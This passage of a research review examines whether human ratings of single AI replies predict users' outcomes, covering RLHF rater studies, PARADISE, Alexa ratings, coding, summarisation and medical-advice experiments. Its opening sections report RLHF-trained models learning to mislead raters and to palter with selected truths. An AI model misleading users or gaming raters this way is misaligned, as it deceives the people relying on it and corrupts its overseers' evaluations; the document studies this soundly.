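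Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the training made this result likely. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not have answered about 86 to 88% of the questions from the text it was given, and the reward model never saw the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When they reran one setting with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the same model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

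They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. Their objection greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF raises approval without improving correctness, at least for questions about passages. In the programming task, only about a third of the prompts were shortened, and they did not rerun the training for that task.

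However, the objection doesn't fully explain the raters' errors. They had the passage and were offered a bonus for being right, but they still accepted seven in ten of the trained model's wrong answers. Before RLHF, they accepted almost half of the model's wrong answers, so training made an existing weakness worse.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring a conversation's outcome, because it tests how well evaluators decided after interacting with an assistant. Before RLHF, paltering (misleading someone with selected truths) harmed their decisions about as much as unverified claims did. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, while vague, hedging language became less misleading. Paltering is difficult for a rater to catch because every sentence may pass a fact-check, as when an assistant tells the tenant about people who won in court but leaves out what it cost them.

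### How much experts, time and instructions can repair

More time should help raters a great deal with questions like those in Wen and colleagues' study. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, so people can evidently answer these questions when they have time to read. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Each rater had three minutes per question, while a group of three to five people would spend a combined 45 to 75 minutes reading the passage.

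The obstacle to thorough checking is largely cost. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that only a check can distinguish an answer with real sources from one that merely appears to have them, and that people collecting preferences tend to skip this check because it is expensive. A company could pay for thorough checks on a small sample, but hurried raters would still produce the rest of its ratings.

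Expert raters may judge better, but this is less well tested. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors that their crowd workers missed, though perhaps because they took more care, not because they knew more. The people who rated programs for Wen and colleagues all had experience with the programming language and could run the code, but their verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time before the model's training and 45.7% after it. The study did not vary the raters' skill or the time limit, so it can't show whether more skill or time would have helped, or by how much.

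Better instructions would help most where raters interpret the question differently. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, several examples and training to reduce but not remove the influence of first impressions. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question before averaging answers from people who mean different things by "helpful". They acknowledge that many ratings are probably already sound, especially where one response is clearly better than the other.

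A housing lawyer with half an hour and clear instructions would very probably catch the wrong deadline in the tenant's letter. She still wouldn't know about the broken blind, which the tenant hasn't mentioned yet, and she could only guess whether the tenant would dare to send such a firm letter. Paying the lawyer more wouldn't give her that information, but asking her for a hindsight rating might. The tenant knows about the blind and whether she would dare to send the letter, but she is badly placed to judge whether the deadline is right.

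## Correlations between ratings of single turns and of whole conversations

Search-engine researchers faced a similar question long before anyone rated chatbots. To compare two engines, they have assessors mark individual documents as relevant to a query or not, and an engine scores well if it puts the relevant documents near the top. Because these scores are based on human judgments of single items, asking whether a higher-scoring engine helps the person searching is much like asking whether a higher-rated reply helps a chatbot's user.

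In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues chose the ranking method whose batch evaluation scores improved most on those of an older method. They then asked people to find as many different answers to a question as they could using each method, and people did no better with the improved one. In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001), Turpin and Hersh found that the improved method did rank relevant documents higher for the queries people typed, but users of the older method seem to have compensated by reading further down the list.

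Later studies reached different conclusions about how general this was. Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance versus Precision Measures for Simple Search Tasks*, found no significant relation between the quality of a results list and the time people took to find one relevant document. Smucker and Jethani (2010), in *Human Performance and Retrieval Precision Revisited*, gave people an interface with few options and found a strong relation. A likely explanation is that people make up for a poor system when the interface allows it. The tenant can do the same by asking for another letter if the first is poor. Two assistants may then differ in how much of her time they take, but not in whether she gets a letter.

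### Satisfaction as success minus costs

PARADISE, which Walker and colleagues published in 1997 for spoken dialogue systems, counts that extra effort as well as success. In the form that Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) give in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, the formula is

performance = α · N(κ) - Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, corrected for lucky guesses. If a timetable service gets 80% of the details of a journey right and guessing would get 25%, κ is (0.80 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25), or 0.73. Each cᵢ measures inefficiency or poor quality, such as the number of turns, the time taken or the number of errors. N converts every quantity to standard deviations above or below its average, so that seconds and turns are on the same scale. To set the weights α and wᵢ, researchers ask users at the end how satisfied they were,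 then use linear regression to find the weights that best predict the answers.

Suppose that α, the weight on task success, is 0.5, and that the formula subtracts only the number of turns, with a weight of 0.3. If a conversation's task success is one standard deviation above average and its number of turns is two standard deviations above average, it scores 0.5 × 1 - 0.3 × 2 = -0.1. The formula predicts that the user is slightly less satisfied than average, even though she got what she wanted.

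PARADISE predicts user satisfaction, which it treats as the goal, from other conversation outcomes, without using ratings of single responses. Its weights may also apply only to the users whose data produced them. Bodigutla and co-authors, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, gave this as a reason to try ratings of individual turns instead.

### Rating Alexa turn by turn

In the first of two studies in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) gave eight people 30 goals to achieve by talking to Alexa. For half of the goals, the users rated each reply from 1 to 5. Three annotators then listened to the recordings and rated the same replies. The correlation between their average ratings and the users' ratings was 0.76.

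That is a high figure for third-party raters, but these raters were instructed to use the user's next message, for instance if she rephrased the request or sounded annoyed. They therefore rated responses in hindsight, unlike a contractor choosing between two letters. It is also easier to notice that Alexa played the wrong song than that a legal deadline is wrong.

For the other half of the goals, the users rated how the whole interaction had gone so far, and three other annotators did the same. The correlation between the annotators' ratings and the users' was only 0.32. The annotators' agreement with each other, which had been 0.94 for single replies, fell to 0.20. They often couldn't tell where one goal ended and the next began. So it may not be enough to show contractors the whole transcript and ask them to rate the interaction so far, at least when the user pursues several goals in one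 session.

In the same study, ten users, half of them new to Alexa, gave 1,042 ratings of whole conversations. A statistical model that used signals such as interruptions and speech-recognition confidence distinguished satisfied from dissatisfied users 68% of the time. Adding the average turn rating raised this to 79%. These turn ratings were estimates from a second model, which had learned from annotators.

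A larger study found a smaller gain. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, collected 3,129 conversations with 20,167 turns. Experts rated the turns, and the users rated the conversations. The models had to predict the users' ratings:

| Model | Correlation with users' ratings of conversations |
|---|---|
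| Regression without turn ratings | 0.60 |
| The same regression with the average estimated turn rating | 0.63 |
| Neural network without turn ratings | 0.66 |
| Neural network that also learned from turn ratings | 0.70 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so the gains of 0.03 and 0.04 could be due to chance. Most of the predictive power came from the text and other signals. Bodigutla and colleagues don't report the plain correlation between the experts' average turn rating and the user's rating of the conversation, which would be more direct evidence.

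The average of single-turn ratings can mislead. In one example, a user asks for a cab to work. The system asks what time and then asks her to confirm a $50 ride, and each of these replies is rated 5. She tells it to cancel, but it confirms the booking and charges her card, which is rated 1. The average is 3.7, which suggests a decent conversation, but the conversation as a whole is rated 1.

Predicting a conversation's rating from its worst reply would work better in this case but worse in others. In a second example, which did not come from the live product, a user tries to book a restaurant and never gets a table. The worst replies are rated 2 and the average is about 3.6, but the user rated the conversation 4. The average is closer to the user's rating here even though the task failed, so a method that predicts satisfaction well would be a poor guide to whether the user got a reservation.

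### When per-turn ratings are the better instrument

Rating whole conversations is not always more sensitive than rating single turns. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues compared five ways for crowd workers to tell chatbots apart. In one, the worker chats and picks the better of two replies at every turn. In another, the worker reads two finished conversations and picks the better chatbot. No method always needed the least work to detect a real difference. Picking replies worked well when the difference was clear from two replies side by side. Comparing finished conversations worked better when the difference emerged only over several turns, such as a tendency to write short replies. The chatbots only made conversation, so neither method could be checked against a task outcome.

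Which turn people rate also matters. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had 38 people judge replies in simulated conversations for professional training. Ratings of the language model's replies fell as the conversations went on, especially for naturalness and for keeping track of the context, while ratings of replies written by people rose. A comparison of opening replies would have missed most of the gap between the two, so even accurate ratings of first replies can give a wrong forecast of the whole conversation.

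### Developers who agreed with wrong answers

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues' own experiment concerned non-functional requirements (the NFR of the title), which are software requirements that no simple test can check. They took 148 from the US law on the privacy of health records and asked whether iTrust, a medical records program built for teaching, met them. They hired 49 programmers and kept 34 after quality checks. Each programmer asked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, about ten requirements, with follow-up questions. For each requirement, Copilot had to give a verdict on a four-step scale, a reason, and the place in the code. The programmers then rated how far they agreed with each final answer, and two experts supplied an answer key.

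Developers agreed with 91% of the verdicts and 94% of the locations. Against the experts' key, the verdicts had an F1 score of 0.381 out of 1, where random answers would get about 0.25. The locations scored 0.203, which doesn't fit the reported precision (0.151) and recall (0.142) if all three are averages over the same requirements, but all three are low. For one requirement, that the program have procedures for creating passwords, Copilot pointed to code that resets passwords, and the developer strongly agreed.

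The developers rated the final answers at the end of their own conversations, and they missed the errors even though they could read code. But they didn't rate each turn, and comparing two averages can't show whether they rated correct answers somewhat higher than wrong ones.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also fitted a PARADISE formula to the developers' satisfaction with the whole session. They began with 21 possible predictors and removed the least significant one at a time until three remained. Satisfaction was lower when replies were longer and when more turns consisted of giving information, and higher when Copilot took the initiative more often. Task success was the last predictor they removed, with a p-value of 0.134. They conclude in their slides that being right did not predict satisfaction.

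The data are too limited for that. After removing outliers, the researchers had 32 conversations. With a sample that small, a simple correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about six times in ten. Task success also hardly varied. It was the sum of three accuracy scores, with a possible maximum of 3, a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Every developer used the same assistant, which was wrong most of the time. A better test would give developers assistants of very different quality, as the RealHumanEval experiment did.

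Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also warn developers not to train an assistant to score well on their satisfaction formula, because it would become more convincing without becoming more accurate. That advice would hold even if a larger study found some effect of accuracy, because the formula gives accuracy no weight and training on it would not reward the assistant for being right.

### Comparing assistants by their averages

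Correlations look much stronger when researchers average many conversations per assistant. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. Some chatted freely, some had a topic and goals, and some had to complete a task, such as booking a flight in a simulated system. Everyone then rated their conversation from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction and four other qualities.

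The correlation with satisfaction was 0.773 for response quality, 0.781 for effectiveness at the task and 0.626 for naturalness. These figures must come from individual conversations, because the published averages for the seven assistants give a correlation of about 0.98 between response quality and satisfaction. Both calculations use the same ratings from the same people, but averaging about 110 conversations per assistant removes most of the variation specific to one user or chat.

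Neither number is based on single-response ratings, though, because both ratings covered the entire conversation. The same person also gave both, minutes apart. If her general impression affects how she rates response quality, as it affected how the crowd workers judged accuracy in Hosking and colleagues' study, the two ratings will agree more than they should. The effectiveness rating may be better grounded for the jobs in simulated systems, because an on-screen panel showed participants which required steps the assistant had completed.

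Gan and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.851 between users' satisfaction with each assistant and its average score on 40 benchmark tasks. This doesn't show how well ratings of single responses predict satisfaction. With only seven assistants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.98. Part of what the benchmarks miss may be how well the replies connect to each other. One participant said the chat felt "more like a series of individual responses" than a flowing conversation, and about a fifth of the 621 people with a complaint mentioned stilted flow.

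*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it scores each reply. In its simulated environments, an assistant watches someone carry out a task, such as cooking a burger, and gives advice. Two language models, rather than people, judge whether each reply is factually right, relevant to the situation, usable, responsive to what the user wants and concise. These judges also know the true state of the kitchen and see what the user does next, information that few human raters could have.

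For the comparison with people, 45 participants each worked with three unnamed assistants in the simulated kitchen and ranked them, which gave 135 pairwise comparisons. In 78.5% of these, the participant preferred the assistant with the higher average reply score. This is good evidence that averaged scores of single replies can reflect what users experience, at least at the model level. But the test is narrow, because the 135 comparisons cover only three pairs of assistants, and a random order of three matches any given order one time in six. It also doesn't show whether the better-scored of two replies leads to the better conversation.

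### Why a weak correlation may be only noise

The drop from 0.98 to 0.77 in the voice study is partly the effect of noise. Two raters often score one reply differently, and the same user might judge the same conversation differently on another day. Statisticians describe this by a measure's reliability, which is the correlation that two independent repeats of the same measurement would have. If the errors are random, then

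observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

Take a true correlation of 0.8, with reliabilities of 0.5 for the ratings and 0.6 for the outcomes. A study would then find a correlation of about

0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 × √0.3 ≈ 0.44

The qualities behind the two measures are closely related, but readers could underestimate this relationship from the observed correlation of 0.44. Averaging the ratings of four independent raters increases reliability from 0.5 for a single rater to 0.8, which raises the observed correlation to 0.55. Even an unlimited number of raters couldn't raise it above 0.62, because the outcome measure would still be noisy.

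The same 0.44 correlation could also come from perfectly reliable measures that are only loosely related. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if they know how reliable the measures are. They can easily estimate the reliability of ratings by having several people rate the same reply. The reliability of the outcome is harder to estimate because the tenant has her conversation only once. Researchers could ask her again a week later how satisfied she was, but she may have heard from the landlord by then, in which case a change in her answer would not be noise.

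The formula that corrects for noise assumes that errors in the rating are unrelated to errors in the outcome. When one person supplies both, a good mood raises both, and the observed correlation can be higher than the true one. The formula also doesn't correct mistakes that raters share, such as preferring a confident letter with the wrong deadline, because it counts agreement between raters as reliability.

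### Why similar models lower the correlation

A correlation also depends on how different the assistants are. Ratings may separate a hopeless assistant from an excellent one and still fail to separate two excellent ones, because the gap in quality has shrunk while everything else that affects the outcome has not. Suppose that ratings and outcomes follow a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. If the full set of assistants has a correlation r, and a study includes only assistants whose ratings have u times the original spread, the correlation becomes

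r′ = ru/√(1 - r² + r²u²)

Starting from 0.8, halving the spread of the ratings lowers the correlation to 0.55, and a quarter of the spread lowers it to 0.32.

The voice study's published averages show this kind of drop, again with benchmark scores instead of ratings. The correlation is 0.85 across all seven assistants, but about 0.18 across the four that users liked best. The lower figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four data points, but a study of only those four assistants would have reported almost no relation.

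Zheng and colleagues tested 17 assistants in their simulated kitchen, this time with language models playing the cook. Across all 17, the rank correlation between average reply score and the share of tasks finished in time is about 0.77. Among the five leading commercial models that don't work in real time, the order is exactly reversed:

| Assistant | Tasks finished in time | Average reply score |
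|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9% | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1% | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.4% | 73.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.9% | 75.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2% | 76.0 |

A narrow range alone would push the correlation towards zero, not below it, so the negative correlation probably has another cause. The same five models also rank in nearly reversed order in a simulation of phone settings. One possible cause is the scoring rule, which makes a reply's overall score depend on whether its facts are right. In the kitchen, replies from the top two finishers passed the factual check about 70% of the time, against 80% or more for the other three. Perhaps the cooks could recover from many of those errors and still finish on time, in which case the rule penalises mistakes that have little effect on the outcome.

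Judging a reply's text also doesn't measure how quickly the reply arrives. The runs in the table gave every assistant the same short delay. When the researchers used each model's real delay, GPT-6 Astra's share of finished tasks fell to 28.4%, because some of its advice arrived after the cook had moved on. Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, finished 42.7% of tasks with an average reply score of 21.2, compared with 68.4 for Astra.

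Developers mostly have to choose within such a narrow range. The top thirty models in the Arena standings described earlier were only 45 points apart. A laboratory deciding between two of these models, or between two versions of its own, can't rely much on a correlation of 0.77 across 17 assistants, some of which finished fewer than one task in ten.

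## Experiments that measure task success with an assistant

Researchers can randomly assign people to different assistants and measure task success, such as whether their code passes a test, instead of satisfaction. If those people also judge single responses along the way, researchers can check whether the assistant whose responses people prefer is also the one that helps them most.

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closest to this design. In the study, 243 people, most of them computer science students, solved programming tasks for 35 minutes. One group had no assistant. Each of the other groups used a single model, either through autocomplete, which shows suggested code in grey whenever the programmer stops typing for two seconds, or through a chat window next to the editor. The autocomplete models were Meta's CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, and OpenAI's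 GPT-3.5. The chat groups used chat versions of these three or GPT-4o, for a total of seven models.

The tasks included writing short algorithms, reshaping tables of data and completing half-written programs. The assistants didn't see the task descriptions, so the programmers had to explain what they wanted. The finished code counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

The researchers measured preference by how often programmers accepted an autocomplete suggestion and how often they copied code from a chat response. Both measures reflect the programmers' own judgments of single responses. At the end, the programmers also rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

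| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat responses copied | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness out of 10 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Time per task, compared with no assistant | +10 s | -64 s | -78 s |

CodeLlama-34b ranked last on all three preference measures, but its users spent less time per task than CodeLlama-7b's. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

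### How strong the programming evidence is

The gap between 5% and 9% is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). If programmers liked the two models equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in five such experiments.

The clearest difference in speed was among the other participants, who used chat. They finished tasks 22.8% faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but copied code from the two models about equally often. The best-supported finding is therefore that copying rates didn't reflect a difference in speed. The data don't establish that people preferred the model that made them slower.

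It is also uncertain whether most of these assistants helped. People without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. People using CodeLlama-34b were 64 seconds faster (p = 0.12) and those using GPT-4o were 60 seconds faster (p = 0.10), but both differences could be due to chance. Only GPT-3.5's saving of 78 seconds was significant (p = 0.04). No assistant significantly changed the number of tasks people completed, though people completed fewer than four tasks each, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers had planned for 50 people per group and ended up with about 30, so they pooled autocomplete and chat users for some comparisons. They also added the GPT-4o group later, without random assignment.

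So few models are not enough to support the claim that the measures "do not correlate". GPT-3.5 ranks first of the three autocomplete models on both acceptance and time saved. CodeLlama-7b ranks second on acceptance, and CodeLlama-34b ranks second on time saved. The rank correlation is 0.5, which a random ordering of three models would match or beat half the time. The result is compatible with acceptance being either a useless signal of time saved or a fairly good one.

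Mozannar and colleagues also compared productivity with scores on HumanEval, a benchmark that judges a model's code by running tests rather than by asking people. HumanEval ranked these three models in the same order as the time savings, but the sizes of the gaps didn't match. CodeLlama-34b's chat version scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b's, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its chat users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from -11.2% to 24.6%. GPT-4o brought no further significant gain in speed.

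### What it means to accept a suggestion

Accepting code differs from choosing the better of two responses in a blind comparison because the programmer sees only one suggestion and often didn't ask for it. Some programmers accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, and others accidentally reject one by continuing to type. Participants were three to ten times more likely to accept suggestions they had requested. Among requested suggestions, they seemed to prefer CodeLlama-34b's to CodeLlama-7b's, the reverse of the order across all suggestions. Part of CodeLlama-34b's low acceptance rate may therefore reflect annoyance at being interrupted.

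The participants' comments point to two other causes. Of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 54% complained that it ignored the context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language, which a contractor could also notice. In chat, the most distinctive complaint was that CodeLlama-34b was slow. It took about ten seconds to respond, while the other two models took about five. A contractor who compares two stored responses doesn't wait for either, so might well rate CodeLlama-34b higher than its users did. Nobody collected such ratings, so the experiment can't show whether they would have predicted who worked faster.

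Which question people are asked may matter too. People who used CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete reported more frustration than those with CodeLlama-7b (13.5 against 11.9 out of 20), but they also thought they had been more successful at the tasks (8.0 against 6.5). These differences were not tested for significance, but a company choosing between the two models would have picked CodeLlama-7b if it had asked only about frustration and CodeLlama-34b if it had asked only about success. Participants also rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although people with the same underlying model performed about equally well with either.

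One measure of single responses, whether accepted code stays in the program, did agree with productivity. It can differ from the acceptance rate. If a programmer accepts nine suggestions from model A and soon deletes six, but accepts five from model B and deletes one, A scores higher on acceptance even though more of B's code remains. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still there, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. Survival is somewhat like a rating given in hindsight, because the programmer has had a chance to read or run the code. But this comparison also covers only three models, and a minute is too short to reveal most bugs.

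### Summaries that raters liked and users rewrote

The relation between ratings and outcomes may differ for tasks other than programming. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, tested four models on five tasks and recorded 1,015 interaction traces, which are logs of what users typed, clicked and saw. Two of the models, TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage, were trained to follow instructions, while Davinci and AI21 Labs' Jumbo were not.

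The HALIE framework classifies every measure by its target (the final output or the process of producing it), its perspective (a third party's or the user's) and its criterion (quality or preference). Standard evaluation covers only one of the eight possible combinations, a third party's view of the output's quality. If a tenant writes a letter with an assistant, a contractor's score for the letter is this kind of measure. How often the tenant has to rewrite the letter is a measure of process, and whether she enjoyed working on it is a first-person preference.

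The summarisation task is the most relevant here because it compares third-party ratings of single responses with the work users did to correct them. A model summarised a news article, and a user corrected the summary. The system then gave the corrected version to the model as an example for the next article. Eighteen other people rated a sample of the model's original summaries. They judged whether the article supported everything in the summary (consistency), whether the summary contained only important information (relevance), and whether it was well organised (coherence).

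| Model | Consistent (raters) | Relevance out of 5 (raters) | Coherence out of 5 (raters) | Words edited (users) | Helpfulness out of 5 (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 65% | 4.07 | 4.70 | 12.4 | 4.20 |
| Davinci | 57% | 3.70 | 4.53 | 14.2 | 3.80 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 3.80 | 4.60 | 15.1 | 3.30 |
| TextBabbage | 89% | 4.15 | 4.51 | 16.3 | 3.40 |

Raters scored TextBabbage's summaries highest for consistency and relevance, but users edited them the most. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the raters' scores and how little users had to edit was 0.8 for coherence, -0.2 for consistency and -0.4 for relevance. Four models are too few to make any of these figures reliable, but the same raters' scores for the same summaries predicted editing better or worse depending on which quality they were rating.

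TextBabbage mostly copied long passages from the article, which makes false statements unlikely. Users lengthened its summaries from 20 words to 33 on average, so the problem may have been missing information, which none of the three rating questions covered. Users also edited TextDavinci's summaries less as a session went on and TextBabbage's more. Lee and colleagues suspect that TextDavinci made better use of earlier corrections, which an outside rater can't judge without knowing what those corrections were. However, only 39 people did the editing, and the number of edits measures their effort rather than the quality of the final summaries.

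### Chatting, crosswords and metaphors

First-person ratings of single replies were better predictors in HALIE's social conversations. Users chatted with one of four models about an everyday situation, then marked which replies had various faults or merits and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would want to talk to the chatbot again. The share of replies that sounded human put the models in the same order as willingness to return, though the shares ranged only from 89% to 93%. The share of replies that users found interesting predicted this willingness poorly. Davinci had the lowest share (27%) but the second-highest willingness to return (3.80, behind TextDavinci's 4.09).

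Users rated TextDavinci above Davinci on nearly every quality, yet they said the same share of replies from each, 9%, made them not want to talk to the chatbot again. Davinci did better only on specificity: users judged 92% of its replies specific to what they had said, against 83% for TextDavinci. Lee and colleagues suggest that this made up for its weaknesses. If so, averaging many quality scores could hide the one that users care about. But all of these measures are opinions from the same people, and a pleasant conversation has no separate measure of success.

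In a crossword experiment, people worked on a puzzle for 30 minutes with a model to consult, then rated its helpfulness. TextDavinci came first both in helpfulness (3.14 out of 5) and in the share of letters its users got right (63%). TextBabbage came second in helpfulness (2.27), but its users did worst, getting 47% of letters right, compared with 55% for Davinci users and 56% for Jumbo users. TextBabbage gave fluent wrong answers, such as that the United States won the 2018 World Cup. The ratings covered the whole session, so people can misjudge how much an assistant helped even after using it for half an hour.

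In the metaphor task, by contrast, higher acceptance rates went with good results. Users accepted 71% of Davinci's suggestions, the highest rate for any model, and spent the least time per sentence with it. Other people rated the finished sentences, and those written with the more often accepted models were at least as good as the rest. Only 32 people wrote metaphors, and the differences in finished quality were not significant. The pattern is still plausible, because a writer can tell immediately whether a metaphor appeals to her, while a programmer may have to run code to see whether it works.

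For question answering, Lee and colleagues compared each model's own score on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, with the scores of people who consulted the model. The predictor here is an exam score rather than a human rating. TextBabbage did worst on the nutrition questions when it answered alone, but people who consulted it tied for the best result. There were only six nutrition questions, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals were a minority.

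### Medical advice

A person deciding whether a headache needs an ambulance can't check the answer the way a programmer can by running code or a crossword solver can by looking at the crossing letters. In a study led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, participants read descriptions of patients, written by doctors, and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. They used either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home.

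Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain and ten scenarios. When given a full scenario directly, the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, the control group chose the right level of care about as often but named a relevant condition more often, in 47.0% of cases.

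Much of the loss happened before the right condition came up. VentureBeat describes a participant with a gallstones scenario who mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but left out where the pain was and how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described symptoms of the same bleeding on the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" was advised to go to hospital, while the one who reported a "terrible" headache was advised to lie down in a dark room.

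The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. GPT-4o suggested at least one in 65.7% of its conversations, but participants included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since 94.9% is an average over three models and 65.7% is for GPT-4o alone, but roughly half of the fall came before the chatbot named a relevant condition and half after. One reason, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, is that the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which people struggled to tell apart. Blackburn's *Bot-ched advice* (2025) reports that in other cases the participant had lost track of the condition by the end.

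A third-party rater could easily miss both problems. The reply about indigestion looks reasonable to someone who sees only the message about a takeaway, and the tenant's letter looks complete to someone who doesn't know about the broken blind. A doctor who finds the right diagnosis in a reply may also rate it highly without knowing that the patient will pass over it. But the trial didn't include such ratings, so nobody knows how raters would have judged these replies.

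The researchers also replaced the people with language models told to act as patients and not to use medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so a test that used them instead of people would have underestimated the drop from 94.9% by more than two-fifths. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* also reports that the simulated patients didn't behave like the real participants. The real participants were themselves acting out a script. A person who is actually ill could answer questions that no script covers, but might also be too frightened or in too much pain to describe their symptoms well.

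### Exam questions turned into conversations

The medical scenarios left people to decide what to report. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether a similar gap appears when users can see the complete question. They used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment, and paid participants a small bonus for each correct answer. Each participant had to consult either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some used the chatbot from the start, while others first tried each question alone.

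GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when the models answered by themselves. The gap shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who had first answered alone. GPT-4o's users did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. Llama's users did worse on 39% and better on 44%, partly because Llama made more mistakes and its users caught some of them.

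For individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy when working alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Random variation explains only a small part of the gap between this and a perfect correlation. Chang and colleagues calculated that if users' accuracy had followed the same distribution as the model's, the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

ChatBench also examined conversations in which users got a question wrong although GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 trials. In most of these conversations, the user never received a right answer to accept or ignore. GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 43% of them, a wrong answer in 21%, and the right answer in only 36%. Most of these users did not open with anything close to the original question, and they often left out information it contained. GPT-4o also classified the conversations, so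 the exact percentages may be somewhat off. Only about a third of all conversations followed the exam's pattern, with the user asking the full question, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer.

The assistants were still useful. When people answered a question first and then consulted the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

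The format of the benchmark also made a large difference. Benchmarks often require a model to answer with a single letter. Scores from this format, with a few worked examples in the prompt, differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, as it would to a user, the average error fell to 10 points. Making a test more like the conversation it represents can evidently make it a much better predictor.

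### From exam scores to human ratings

The medical trial and ChatBench compare exam-style scores, not human ratings, with what people achieve, so neither shows that human ratings fail to predict outcomes. Raters might predict outcomes better than an exam does, because they can rate a reply that clearly states the likely diagnosis above a muddled list of five, while exam scoring may count both as correct. They might also predict outcomes worse, because they can be persuaded by a confident wrong answer that exam scoring would mark as wrong.

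One cause of the gap also applies to some ratings. Exam questions are complete, so they don't test how the model copes with an incomplete prompt. Neither do ratings in which a contractor compares two replies to a carefully written prompt. This should be less of a problem when the prompts come from real users, as on Arena, although a contractor rating the replies still can't see what the user left out.

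Researchers could test this with existing data. Chang and colleagues have published 7,336 conversations with the users' final answers, and many of these conversations concern the same question and the same model. Raters could compare two first replies without knowing how the conversations ended. If users who received the preferred reply answered the question correctly more often, that would be direct evidence that ratings of single replies predict the outcomes of conversations. The users' opening messages would differ, so the raters would have to see them, and the analysis would have to account for some users having written better ones.

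### Newer assistants

The models in all of these experiments are now old. HALIE's predate ChatGPT, and GPT-4o, the strongest in the other three, came out in 2024. A family doctor who worked on the Oxford trial argued in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (April 2026) that studies of patient triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but didn't name the studies. A newer model could help a great deal if it asks about a decisive symptom the user left out, but more knowledge alone would help little in that case.

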